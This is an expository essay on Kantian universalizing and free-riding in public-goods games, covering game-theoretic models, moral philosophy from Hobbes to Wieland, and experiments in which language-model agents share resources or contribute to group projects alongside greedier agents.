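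The ten neighbors from Schelling's example can show how this works. Each can pay 1 toward a project, and every payment returns 0.4 to each neighbor. Paying therefore costs a neighbor 0.6 on balance, whatever the others do. If everyone paid, each would gain 3. A neighbor who expects a share s of the others to pay will pay too if

3γ + βs ≥ 0.6 + α(1 − s).

The left-hand side is the moral reason to pay plus the discomfort of letting others pay. The right-hand side is the net cost of paying plus the discomfort of paying when others don't. If α and β are both 0.6, the neighbor's threshold is 100% when γ = 0, 75% when γ = 0.1, 50% when γ = 0.2, and zero once γ reaches 0.4.

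If α and β are both zero, s drops out, so the neighbor pays if γ is at least 0.2 and otherwise doesn't, regardless of what the others do. In Alger's model, then, people set conditions because they compare sacrifices, and universalizing only makes those conditions less demanding. This agrees with the earlier result that homo moralis cooperates conditionally in a prisoner's dilemma only if it gives up a different amount by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector. Here the amount is always 0.6.

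In Alger's model, the first to contribute must be a *committed contributor*, an agent whose threshold is zero. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium only if there is no such agent. Suppose a new technology makes contributions more valuable, as happened when solar panels became more efficient. Everyone's threshold falls, but if nobody was contributing before, nobody starts until somebody's threshold reaches zero.

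To illustrate the model, Alger uses preferences estimated from the choices of 95 participants in an earlier experiment. If contributing costs 1 and gives everyone 0.05, 14 of the 95 would contribute in equilibrium. The number rises to 38 for a benefit of 0.075, 60 for 0.1 and 68 for 0.15. Each case has only one equilibrium, and relatively few participants are conditional contributors. Most would contribute or refuse whatever the others did. In a group like this, the fragility of cascades would matter less than Roemer's remarks about strikes suggest. He describes how a few undeterred Nash players can cause a whole strike to unravel.

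### Choosing whether to universalize

*Universalizing and the we* (Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, 2020) treats universalizing as a choice an agent makes in a particular situation, whereas a conditional Kantian's threshold is part of its character. The players face a prisoner's dilemma and decide both whether to cooperate and whether to universalize.

In a preprint of *Universalizing and The We*, a player who universalizes receives a "psychic" payoff equal to what she would have earned if the other player had acted as she did. She gets R for cooperating, even if the other player defects, and P for defecting, even if the other player cooperates. The preprint compares these adjustments to forgiveness and guilt. A player who doesn't universalize gets the usual payoff.

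Since R is greater than P, a player who universalizes always cooperates. The real choice is between universalizing, which is always worth R, and ordinary defection, which is worth T against a cooperator and P against a defector. If both players universalize with probability p, they are indifferent between the two when

R = pT + (1 − p)P, so p = (R − P)/(T − P).

The agents universalize more often when mutual cooperation offers a larger gain and less often when the temptation to free-ride is greater. In the two-agent contribution game with contributions of 1 or 2, where T = 2.5, R = 2, P = 1.5 and S = 1, they universalize half the time.

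This choice depends on the stakes, but it depends on the partner in the opposite way from conditional cooperation. A player who knows her partner will defect prefers to universalize, because a psychic payoff of 2 is better than 1.5. If she knows her partner will cooperate, she prefers to defect and get 2.5. The model therefore has two more equilibria, each with one player universalizing and the other taking advantage of it. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh set these aside because a moral rule should require the same of both players.

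Two agents who each universalize half the time get an average material payoff of 1.75, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Against a partner who always defects, such an agent averages 1.25 and its partner averages 2. The agent suffers absolute exploitation, but half as much as an agent that always cooperates.

The probability p doesn't depend on S, the payoff of a lone cooperator, so an agent following this rule cooperates as often when exploitation would ruin it as when exploitation would barely affect it. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −5, two such agents would again cooperate half the time, but they would average only 0.25 each, less than if both always defected. The published abstract states that two agents of this kind do better materially than at the Nash equilibrium. The preprint adds a condition on the payoffs that this example doesn't meet.

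### Measuring contributions from the Nash level

An agent can also respond to its partner without setting a threshold or choosing when to universalize. For example, Sloev and Lianos propose a Kantian that applies the multiplicative test only to what each agent gives above the Nash level. This Kantian gives the Nash amount to a Nash player and the efficient amount to another Kantian.

In the two-agent contribution game, the Nash level is 1. If an agent contributes z more than this and its partner contributes y more, the agent earns 1.5 + y − z²/2. Multiplying both extras by a would change the agent's earnings to 1.5 + ay − a²z²/2. For positive extras, these earnings are highest at a = 1 exactly when z² = y, so the Kantian's extra is the square root of its partner's.

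Which outcomes pass the multiplicative test depends on where the scale starts. Sloev and Lianos call this *reference-point dependence*. A Nash partner's contribution scales up along with the Kantian's if the scale starts at zero, but not if it starts at the Nash level.

| Pair | Payoffs if the scale starts at zero | Payoffs if it starts at the Nash level |
|---|---|---|
| Two Kantians | 2 each | 2 each |
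| Kantian and Nash player | 1.31 and 2.12 | 1.5 each |
| Two Nash players | 1.5 each | 1.5 each |

The same pattern holds whenever both agents gain a constant amount from each unit and the cost of giving another unit keeps rising. If agents meet at random and a share k of them are Kantians, a Kantian in the example earns 1.5 + k/2 on average, while a Nash player always earns 1.5. The Kantian type is therefore evolutionarily stable. A population of Nash players is also in equilibrium, since a lone Kantian earns no more than the others, but any positive share of Kantians would grow.

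Sloev and Lianos's Kantian escapes exploitation because its test uses what the partner actually gives. Starting from the Nash outcome is not enough to protect an agent. The equal-gain universalizers in Grillo (2026) also start there, but in the symmetric contribution game they give 2 even to a Nash partner and are left with only 1.

That test doesn't work for contributions below the Nash level, which Sloev and Lianos exclude. If a partner gives only 0.5, its extra is −0.5, and the Kantian would always prefer to shrink both extras to zero. No contribution by the Kantian passes the test, so the rule doesn't specify what the Kantian should give.

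### The token contributor

Sloev and Lianos compare Kantians only with Nash players, but the Kantian rule is weaker against a partner who knows it and can commit to a contribution first. The following calculations, which are not in their paper, show how little such a partner has to contribute and what happens as these partners become more common.

If this partner gives an extra y, its payoff is 1.5 + √y − y²/2. The square root rises steeply near zero, so even a tiny extra raises its payoff.

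| Partner's extra | Kantian's extra | Partner earns | Kantian earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.505 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 1.63 |
| 0.63 | 0.79 | 2.10 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Any extra between about 0.30 and 1 earns the partner more than the 2 that each of two Kantians would earn. An ordinary Nash player would not contribute extra, because it takes the Kantian's contribution as fixed and so expects any extra to lower its own payoff. Measuring from the Nash level protects the Kantian from Nash players, but not from partners who commit to a token contribution.

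This exploitation is only relative, but it undermines the claim of stability once token contributors can appear. Suppose they give everyone they meet the most profitable extra, 0.63. Each row of the next table shows what one type earns against each of the three types.

| | Against a Kantian | Against a token contributor | Against a Nash player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Token contributor | 2.10 | 1.93 | 1.30 |
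| Nash player | 1.50 | 2.13 | 1.50 |

Token contributors do better than Kantians do, both against Kantians and against token contributors, so they can take over a population of Kantians. Nash players can then invade, because they earn 2.13 against token contributors, who earn only 1.93 against one another. Once nearly everyone is a Nash player, token contributors lose out and Kantians can spread again.

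If token contributors can recognize Kantians and give the extra only to them, the result is milder. Token contributors earn just 1.5 with each other, so they do well only while they are rare. The population settles at about 77% Kantians and 23% token contributors, and both earn about 1.96. The token contributors persist, but the Kantians earn only slightly less than the 2 they would earn on their own.

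If a reciprocator matched its partner's extra contribution, as Sugden's principle requires, the partner would have no incentive to give only a token amount. When the reciprocator matches any extra up to 1, a partner who gives y extra earns 1.5 + y − y²/2, which is highest at y = 1. A partner who can commit first therefore does best by giving the full efficient contribution, and both earn 2.

But two reciprocators who start with an extra of 0.01 each have no reason to go higher. If two of Sloev and Lianos's Kantians start at 0.01 and respond to each other in turn, their extras rise to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, and keep approaching 1. This happens because each answers a small extra with a larger one, which also makes a token contribution profitable.

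## Whether a conditional maxim can still be universal

Someone who cooperates whatever others do follows a rule that everybody could share, but free-riders can exploit her. She is safer if she adds conditions, but if people may add any conditions they like, they can make almost any conduct look universal. A free-rider could claim that he too follows a rule for everyone, namely to contribute unless enough others already do. The problem is to find a condition that protects cooperators without excusing free-riders.

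### Hobbes and Kant on assurance

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines people without a government, each with a right to do anything that helps them survive. His second law of nature is that people should give up this right for the sake of peace, and be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. He equates this with the Golden Rule. But the law applies only "when others are so too", because a person who gave up the right alone would "expose himself to prey", which Hobbes thinks nobody is obliged to do.

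Hobbes takes a similar view of agreements. If no power can enforce an agreement, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, so any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. He does not extend this excuse to someone whose partner has already performed. He imagines a "fool" who asks why he should keep his word when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes answers that people who knew of this attitude would not accept the fool as an ally, and that the fool can't reasonably count on their failing to notice. This answer is less convincing where people can't tell who holds this attitude, but the condition clearly excuses people only from going first, not from reciprocating.

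Kant accepts part of this view. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he holds that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless that person assures them of the same restraint. But he also holds that people have a duty to set up a public authority that can give everyone this assurance. He is far less willing to accept such conditions on duties that no authority enforces, such as everyday honesty.

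### Korsgaard's two levels

Kant held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer at the door who asks whether his intended victim is inside. Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) examines whether Kant's own principles support this.

Korsgaard's version of the universal-law test asks whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everybody used it for that purpose. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. A lie to the murderer passes, because he has presumably hidden his intentions and thinks you don't know what he is. He would therefore expect an honest answer even if everybody always lied to murderers. Korsgaard admits that this maxim evades the test more than it passes it. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes her reading and argues that the universal-law test rules out such lies as well.

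Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, is stricter than the universal-law test. People can't agree to what you do if you deceive or coerce them, so by this standard even the lie to the murderer is wrong. Korsgaard concludes that Kant set a standard for a world in which others behave well, then applied it everywhere. She proposes a two-level theory modeled on John Rawls's theory of justice. When people deal with evil, the Formula of Humanity becomes a goal to work toward instead of a rule to live by, while the universal-law test still applies.

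She also thinks self-respect gives people a reason to resist. The murderer relies on your honesty because it makes you predictable, and you owe it to yourself not to let him use it. A universalizer whom others exploit could say the same about her own predictability.

But this argument may not apply to ordinary free-riders. Korsgaard bases the right to resist on the other person's use of deception or force, and a Nash player who openly contributes little uses neither. Her argument fits much better with an impostor who fakes a Kantian signal.

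It may also permit too much. In another of Korsgaard's examples, a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey to find people who meet his criteria for a gift. You see through this and could get the money by lying. Korsgaard accepts that her argument can't show this lie to be impermissible, although she thinks the best response is to tell him that you know what he is doing. His deception removes his protection against being lied to, and the universal-law test doesn't require that the lie be told in self-defense.

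### The ideal-world objection

Derek Parfit raised a related problem in *On What Matters* (2011). Podgorski explains it in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* using simple rule consequentialism, which judges rules by their results when everyone follows them. If everyone followed the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful, so the rule scores very well. But where some people are violent, those who follow it can't defend themselves or anyone else.

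An obvious repair to "never use violence" is to add "unless someone else does so first, and then only in defense". The new rule is much better in practice, but both rules get the same result on the test, because if everyone followed either one, nobody would ever be violent. "Never use violence unless someone else does so first, and then kill as many people as you can" also gets the same result. The test's result doesn't depend on what a rule requires in situations that would never arise if everyone followed it.

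Parfit's objection concerns rules that make things worse overall, as pacifism can in a violent world. The exploitation of universalizers is a slightly different problem, because the results are bad only for the person who follows the rule. In the contribution game, a lone universalizer loses less than the others gain between them. A condition that removes one problem does not necessarily remove the other.

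### Four maxims

To see what conditions do, suppose that each of ten agents in the contribution game either cooperates by giving 10 or defects by giving 1. Consider four maxims:

1. Cooperate.
2. Cooperate if enough others do (here, at least five of the nine), and otherwise protect yourself by giving 1.
3. Cooperate if everyone else does, and otherwise do as you like.
4. Defect when enough others cooperate (here, at least six), and otherwise cooperate.

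If followers of the second and third maxims start out cooperating, and followers of the third would like to give 1, each follower ends up with the following payoff.

| Maxim | All ten follow it | Nine follow it, one is a Nash player | Three follow it, seven are Nash players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cooperate | 50 | 41 | −13 |
| 2. Cooperate if enough others do | 50 | 41 | 9.5 |
| 3. Cooperate if everyone does | 50 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
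| 4. Defect when enough others cooperate | 14 for six, 63.5 for four | 14 for six, 63.5 for three | −13 |

"Cooperate" passes any test that looks only at what happens when everyone follows the maxim. It does badly when few people do.

"Cooperate if enough others do" also passes, but only if people start by trusting each other, because otherwise nobody goes first. If everyone follows it, this maxim is therefore never better than the first and may be worse. The conditional pacifist avoids this problem because "unless someone else does so first" specifies how to begin.

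The protective half of the second maxim can also lead an agent to act exactly as a free-rider would. If three others cooperate and a fourth agent protects herself by giving 1, she earns 36.5 while they earn −13. She may only want to avoid a loss, but by Sugden's principle of reciprocity, she would still owe something to the three who contribute.

"Cooperate if everyone does" scores 50, just as the first two maxims do when people start out cooperating. But a single Nash player releases the other nine from any obligation, and their payoffs fall from 41 to 9.5. They are also free to act in ways unrelated to self-protection, such as wrecking the project. We can't distinguish this maxim from the second by universalizing them, because they differ only when somebody defects.

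Ten agents can't all follow the fourth maxim by acting alike. If all ten cooperated, each would see nine others cooperating and would have to defect, and if all ten defected, each would have to cooperate. But they can all follow it if six cooperate and four defect, so the maxim can be universal without everyone taking the same action.

Whether the maxim passes depends on the test. It doesn't defeat its own purpose, because even the six cooperators earn more than they would if everyone played the Nash equilibrium. But the average payoff is only 33.8, so someone choosing a maxim for everyone would prefer the first maxim.

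That preference can reverse when extra contributions are useless. Suppose ten fishers each value a clean lake at 5, cleaning costs each participant 1, and six cleaners are enough. If all ten clean, each gets 4. If all ten follow the fourth maxim, six get 4 and the other four get 5, so four do better and nobody does worse. Few people would object if the fishers drew lots for the four free places. A free-rider takes one without a draw, and universalizing his maxim doesn't show what is wrong with that.

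### Rules for less than full acceptance

Several philosophers have tried to answer the ideal-world objection by imagining that only some people accept a rule. Brad Hooker evaluates rules as if 90% of people accepted them. Michael Ridge averages their results over all levels of acceptance. Parfit looks for rules that do best at every level.

In the contribution game, Hooker's approach excludes the third maxim. If nine of the ten agents accept it, they earn 9.5 each, compared with 41 under the first two. But agents could adopt a new version: "Cooperate if at least eight of the other nine do, and otherwise do as you like." With nine followers, each sees eight others cooperating, so they all cooperate and earn 41. The new version still lets followers do as they like when acceptance is just below the chosen rate.

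Averaging over all group sizes from one follower to ten works better here, because the second maxim comes out highest, as one would hope. Its followers average 20.75, compared with 9.5 for the first maxim, 13.55 for the third and 16.7 for the new version of the third. But these figures include only the followers' own payoffs. Hooker and Ridge, as consequentialists, would count everyone's, and by that measure no maxim ever does better than "cooperate", because each contribution gives the group more than the giver loses.

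Podgorski also objects that any fixed rate seems arbitrary and that the results can depend on who rejects the rule. With 90% acceptance, a rule that the wealthiest 10% should donate half their income achieves a great deal if the poorest 10% reject it, but very little if the wealthiest 10% do.

He also argues that partial acceptance doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that these theories judge what a person should do by imagining changes she can't bring about. *Maxim and Principle Contractualism* (Salomon 2024) illustrates this with a case called Vindictive World. If well-off people generally gave to poverty relief, poverty would end. But few give, and the resentful people who run the charities do more harm than good with the donations they get. If 90% acceptance would end poverty, Hooker's approach still requires a well-off person to give, even though her gift will do harm.

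Salomon considers adding the exception "unless it is not customary to give", but replies that poor people could reasonably object to it, since general acceptance of the principle without it would end their poverty. The second maxim has the same weakness, because if everyone adopts it while nobody is cooperating, nothing changes. Salomon prefers to ask what would happen if the agent followed her maxim over time, without imagining that others adopt it too.

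In *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021), Caleb Perl tries to save rule consequentialism by removing comparisons with how things could have gone. In a later paper, *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, he separates two kinds of ideal-world objection and argues that one begs the question.

### Lyons's collapse argument

A maxim could instead include everything relevant about what others actually do. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that universalizing then makes no difference. Suppose a fisher sees that six others are already cleaning the lake. The lake would stay dirty if everyone stayed at home, but it would be clean if everyone stayed at home *whenever six others were already cleaning*. She would reach the same verdict by considering only the effects of staying at home herself. This reasoning leads naturally to the fourth maxim.

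Podgorski gives a more formal version. Suppose a rule is the best one for everybody to follow, but following it in certain circumstances would produce worse results than another act. Then the same rule with an exception for those circumstances would be better, so the original rule wasn't the best. The best rule must therefore always recommend the act with the best effects.

He also gives two replies. The first, which he credits to Allan Gibbard and to Regan, is that people who each judge their own acts by their effects can fail as a group. Suppose every fisher cleans only if it will make a difference. Six of them cleaning is consistent with this rule, but so is nobody cleaning, since one person cleaning alone would achieve nothing. Regan's Whiff and Poof are in the same position when neither pushes the button.

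The second reply is that the argument works only where everyone follows the rule. Where some people don't, the rule can require something other than the act with the best effects, but that is what makes unconditional pacifism disastrous. Podgorski concludes that rule consequentialists face a dilemma. Either an act's effects in the actual circumstances can override the rule, in which case the theory largely collapses into judging acts one by one, or they can't, in which case imaginary worlds can determine what people should do in the actual one.

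If an agent counts only its own payoff, and its maxim makes an exception for every situation in which defecting would earn it more, it acts as a Nash player would. A condition can therefore protect a universalizer only if the maxim still forbids defecting in some of those situations.

### Unfairness as one objection among others

Salomon (2025) proposes a smaller role for universalizing in *What If Everyone Did That?*. When we ask this question of somebody about to drop litter on a clean street, we are pointing out that he would be making an exception of himself while relying on others' restraint. The question is an objection to free-riding, not a test that every action has to pass. It doesn't apply where nobody else contributes, because a person who doesn't contribute there isn't relying on anyone. Self-defense isn't free-riding either, so this view avoids the pacifist's problem.

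Salomon adds a complaint about unfairness to theories that judge acts individually, such as act contractualism, under which people should do whatever leaves the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible. In the contribution game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 40.5 but raises each other agent's by only 9, so without the complaint about unfairness the agent would always be allowed to defect.

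To fix this, Salomon counts the unfairness itself as a ground for complaint. He finds it plausible that the unfairness of littering outweighs the inconvenience of carrying one's trash home. In the contribution game, the unfairness would have to outweigh a loss of 40.5, and he gives no way to compare the two. He also allows that a large enough benefit might justify an unfair act, as when one fisher uses a bigger boat and spends the extra income on the community.

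### Wieland's proposal

In *Kantian Free Riding* (2024), Jan Willem Wieland keeps the Kantian test but changes the kind of condition a maxim may contain. He imagines a thousand fishers who have agreed to clean their lake. One fisher reasons that his own work would be wasted whether or not enough others clean it. This fisher cares about the lake and doesn't particularly want to take advantage of anyone. But if everyone reasoned like this, the fish would die and he would lose his living. His maxim fails Korsgaard's test because it defeats his own purpose when everyone acts on it.

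Some harmless maxims fail in the same way. A person who plays tennis on Sunday mornings to avoid a wait would have to wait if everyone did this, yet she does nothing wrong. Her maxim would pass if she changed it to "play when others don't". But the fisher's would also pass if he changed it to "skip the cleaning when enough others clean", so conditions about what others *do* can't separate the harmless maxim from the free-riding one.

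Wieland therefore looks at whether people respond to what others *prefer*. The tennis player would stay away if too many others also wanted to play at that time, so the courts won't be crowded if everyone acts on this maxim. The fisher stays at home even if the others would like to stay at home just as much, so nobody cleans the lake if everyone acts on his maxim. People respond to others' preferences in this sense if they would act differently were those preferences different, though they may also have to find out what the preferences are.

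The same distinction applies when the roles are reversed, so a player who insists on Sunday morning however many others want the court fails the test, and a fisher who skips the cleaning only because enough of the others enjoy it passes. According to Wieland, all who fail share the fault of being indifferent to what others want.

### Wieland's hard cases

Preferences are not always easy to identify. Suppose the other fishers want to clean because they think it is their duty. The fisher who stays at home could then claim to be respecting their preference. Wieland replies that the others would still rather not give up their weekend, and that the fisher at home should respond to this preference.

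The case of a selfish husband is harder. His wife does all the housework and says she prefers this, but she may have adapted her wishes to an unfair situation. Wieland thinks the husband has to find out what she really prefers, perhaps by doing his share for some months and then asking her. Asking what she would want if she were not oppressed may not help, because she might then not have married him and would have no preference about their housework.

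Philosophers seem to fail the test, because there would be no food if everybody did philosophy regardless of what others wanted. Wieland accepts that a philosopher who doesn't care at all what others want acts wrongly. He treats competition for scarce jobs differently. An applicant's maxim is to work as hard as possible in the hope of getting the job, and everyone can act on that maxim even though not everyone will succeed.

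In a final example, two of three flatmates enjoy cleaning as exercise and the third never helps. Isabella Trifan holds that he is not free-riding unfairly, because the others don't share his wish to avoid the work. Wieland thinks it depends on the third flatmate's maxim. If he would refuse to help even if the others hated cleaning, he is being unfair, although the flat is just as clean and nobody minds.

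In *Responses*, Parfit argues that the wrongness of an act can't depend on the policy behind it. Someone who always does what is best for himself may keep a promise only to protect his reputation. His motive deserves no credit, but keeping the promise isn't wrong. The point also matters in practice, because cooperators lose the same amount to a considerate defector as to an indifferent one and usually can't observe either one's maxim.

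### What to do about partners who defect

Wieland designed his test to judge free-riders, and it is less helpful to the people they exploit. He says that unconditional cooperation passes. He describes conditional cooperators as well intended, but he doesn't work out when they may stop cooperating.

Agents that universalize can't work out when to cooperate from others' preferences alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators and defectors all want the project to succeed and would all rather not contribute. They differ only in what they do. Wieland writes that in social dilemmas people should cooperate if others also prefer to avoid the costs, a condition that leaves out what those others do. Read literally, it would oblige a fisher to keep cleaning even when 999 others refuse, because the refusers have that preference too. Hobbes thought nobody has to accept that position.

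A more charitable reading starts from the fault Wieland wants to identify, which is wanting others to do what one won't do oneself. A fisher who stops cleaning because too few others clean for the lake to be saved doesn't have this fault. If everyone began by cleaning and stopped only in that situation, the lake would stay clean. On this reading she may stop, and Salomon's account also permits this, since she isn't relying on anyone else's work.

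The difficult cases are those where some people still cooperate and their work still does some good. When three of ten agents give 10, a fourth who gives 1 benefits from their contributions whether or not she means to. The others' conduct could then determine whether she may protect herself, while the remaining cooperators' preferences could limit how she does it. If the four can recognize one another, they could scale back together as exclusive universalizers do, each giving 4 and earning 14. She would earn less than the 36.5 she could get by defecting, but the other three would each earn 14 instead of −13.

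## Universalizing AI agents among other AI agents

Researchers have built AI agents that universalize, and they have put cooperative AI agents in groups with greedy ones. They seem to have rarely combined the two in one experiment, so much of what we can say about universalizing AI agents among free-riders is inference. Most of the experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as players.

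### Asking "What if everybody did that?"

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource such as a lake. In the lake scenario, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can take 10 tons each every month, or 120 tons each over a year, but if they take 20 tons each, they empty the lake in the first month.

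In one test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to every agent's memory: if everyone takes more than a stated sustainable amount, the resource will shrink next month. On average, this "universalization" prompt made the resource last four months longer and raised each agent's total gain by 29 units.

The sentence prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also tells the agent the sustainable limit. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) suggests that stating the limit matters. Without the sentence, groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o kept the lake's fish from dying out all year but caught only 71 tons each. With it, they caught 116. These agents were already too cautious, so they probably gained from knowing the limit, not from a new reason for restraint. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which went from 20 tons to 120, either part of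 the sentence could explain the improvement.

Every agent in these groups received the same sentence, so the test can't show how universalizers fare among agents that don't universalize.

### Greedy newcomers and careless partners

Piatti and colleagues tested a free-rider separately, without the universalization prompt. Four GPT-4o agents managed a resource for three months before a fifth joined that was told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain fell from 66 units to 35. Gains also became much less equal. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month but cut back after the others talked to it. Even a selfish agent has some reason to listen in this game, because it also loses if the resource collapses.

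Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V3, a larger Chinese model that sustains the lake when it shares it only with copies of itself. They also left out the universalization prompt.

| Group | Months survived | Average catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 96 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24 |
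| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 24 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 |

A lone GPT-4o-mini gained greatly from its DeepSeek partners, who did somewhat worse than they would have among themselves. The DeepSeek agents adapted by persuading it to accept a limit and by taking less than usual when the lake had to recover. But agents can talk only after the first harvest, and with three careless agents the lake collapsed before then.

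A model that succeeded among copies of itself could still fail with one careless partner. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the lake for a full year, but four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months.

### An algorithm that universalizes

In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) design a learning algorithm with universalizing built in. It modifies Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each situation and updates it with experience. A Kant-Q agent's table contains only outcomes in which everyone acts alike. After each round, the agent learns whether all the others took the same action, and it updates its table only if they did. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such agents learn the simple Kantian equilibrium.

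In a version of the GovSim lake, Kant-Q agents in groups of 5 and of 200 each learned to take 10 tons and caught the full 120. Ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month. However, the Kant-Q agents had agreed in advance on a random seed, a starting number that made them try the same actions at the same time during training. Five Kant-Q agents that experimented independently caught only 50 tons each, because their actions matched so rarely that they learned very little.

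Bharadwaj and colleagues gave all agents in a group the same algorithm. They acknowledge that Kant-Q neither detects nor punishes a defector, but don't measure how much it loses to one. The following calculation is not in their paper but uses their prisoner's dilemma, which has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents value each future round at 90% of the one before, so permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each agent. One round of mutual defection followed by permanent mutual cooperation is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

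Suppose a Kant-Q agent learns these values among its own kind and then meets a partner that always defects. Their actions match only when the agent tries defection, and what it then learns is consistent with the value of 28. It never revises the value of 30 for cooperation, because the two never cooperate together. So however long they play, apart from occasional experiments, the agent keeps cooperating and earns 0 per round while its partner earns 5.

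If the agent instead meets the defector before it has learned anything, it ends up defecting. Its table starts with random values between 0 and 1. The first time it defects in a situation, it raises the value of defection there to at least 1, above its value for cooperation. It then earns 1 per round, as a Nash player would. This universalizer's vulnerability depends on the partners it had during training.

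A free-rider could do even better on the lake. Suppose four trained Kant-Q agents take 10 tons each in the first month and a fifth agent takes 50. The remaining 10 tons double to 20. The smallest catch a Kant-Q agent can request is 5 tons, which would empty the lake if all five agents took it. So the Kant-Q agents request nothing and wait for the stock to recover, just as the universalizer stays at home in the two-player fishing example. The free-rider can then take 10 tons every month, and the lake will double back to 20 each time. After a year it has caught 160 tons, and the others have caught 10 each.

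Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having the agent test whether others are Kantian and switch to its best response if they aren't. They also propose agents that universalize whole policies instead of single actions. Such an agent could ask whether it would want everyone to play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Kant-Q's table can't represent that question. Both ideas are still only proposals.

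### Fine-tuning toward homo moralis

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o to act like homo moralis with κ = ½. They used 400 solved examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. They trained another version to be purely self-interested.

Ordinary GPT-4o nearly always cooperated unless its partner had defected first. But it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, and Lu and colleagues estimated its κ at 0.05, compared with 0.10 for human participants. After the moral training, the estimate rose to 0.41. The moral version cooperated 98% of the time when it moved first, 89% after its partner had cooperated and 6% after its partner had defected.

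The formula for homo moralis explains why this universalizer protects itself against a partner that has already defected. Suppose its strategy is to cooperate first and to return cooperation. If both players follow this strategy, nobody defects, so the universalized payoff is the same whatever the strategy prescribes after a defection. That choice therefore depends only on the actual payoff, which is higher if the universalizer defects too. Parfit's ideal-world objection relies on the same indifference that protects the universalizer here.

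A universalizer that moves first has no such protection. Lu and colleagues asked their models for strategies without having them play each other, but one can combine the strategies to calculate the payoffs. In the game with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, the moral version always cooperated when moving first and always returned cooperation when moving second. The self-interested version also cooperated when moving first, but never returned cooperation. If the two were paired and each was equally likely to move first, the moral version would earn 32.5 on average and the self-interested one 72.5. The moral version would earn less than the 55 it would get with another moral version, but more than the 20 it would get from mutual defection.

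The moral version's expectations of other players could add to the risk. When asked, it predicted that 85% of first movers would cooperate and 80% of second movers would return cooperation. Among the human participants, both rates were only about 30%. The training examples had assumed similarly low rates, so the model seems to have come to expect more cooperation than its training justified.

Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices as two competing sellers. Two homo moralis sellers should charge more than two Nash sellers, because each would like both prices to be higher. But when the prompt encouraged competition, two moral versions often charged slightly less than the Nash price. Lower prices are good for customers, but the result suggests that the training didn't teach the model to universalize in general.

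### Reasoning models and fair shares

Language models may free-ride even when nobody tells them to be greedy. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public-goods game in which they could also reward and punish each other. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and counted as a free-rider 69% of the time. o1-mini earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 that agents get when nobody contributes, while Llama earned 46.8. The results are for each model separately, so they don't show how much o1-mini would have earned among more generous partners.

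Among more recent models, reasoning and non-reasoning models don't always behave differently. In *CoopEval* (2026), every model of both kinds defected throughout the ordinary social dilemmas.

Other recent models contribute a fair share so reliably that they look like universalizers. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models from different developers in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a set probability. Four of the models contributed about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every probability tested above zero.

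An agent that universalizes over its own expected payoff wouldn't contribute when p is below one half. If everyone contributes 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − p), which is 36 at p = 0.1, for example. Strong risk aversion might explain why the models contributed anyway, but four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues call this behavior a default and draw no conclusion about the models' reasoning.

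### Who lost in mixed groups

In Huynh and colleagues' game, all members of a group face the same risk, so a member who contributes less than another always earns at least as much. Grok 4.20 contributed the most and earned less than every model it played with. GPT-5.6 Luna took advantage of Grok's contributions, giving only 10.5 units when it played with five Groks.

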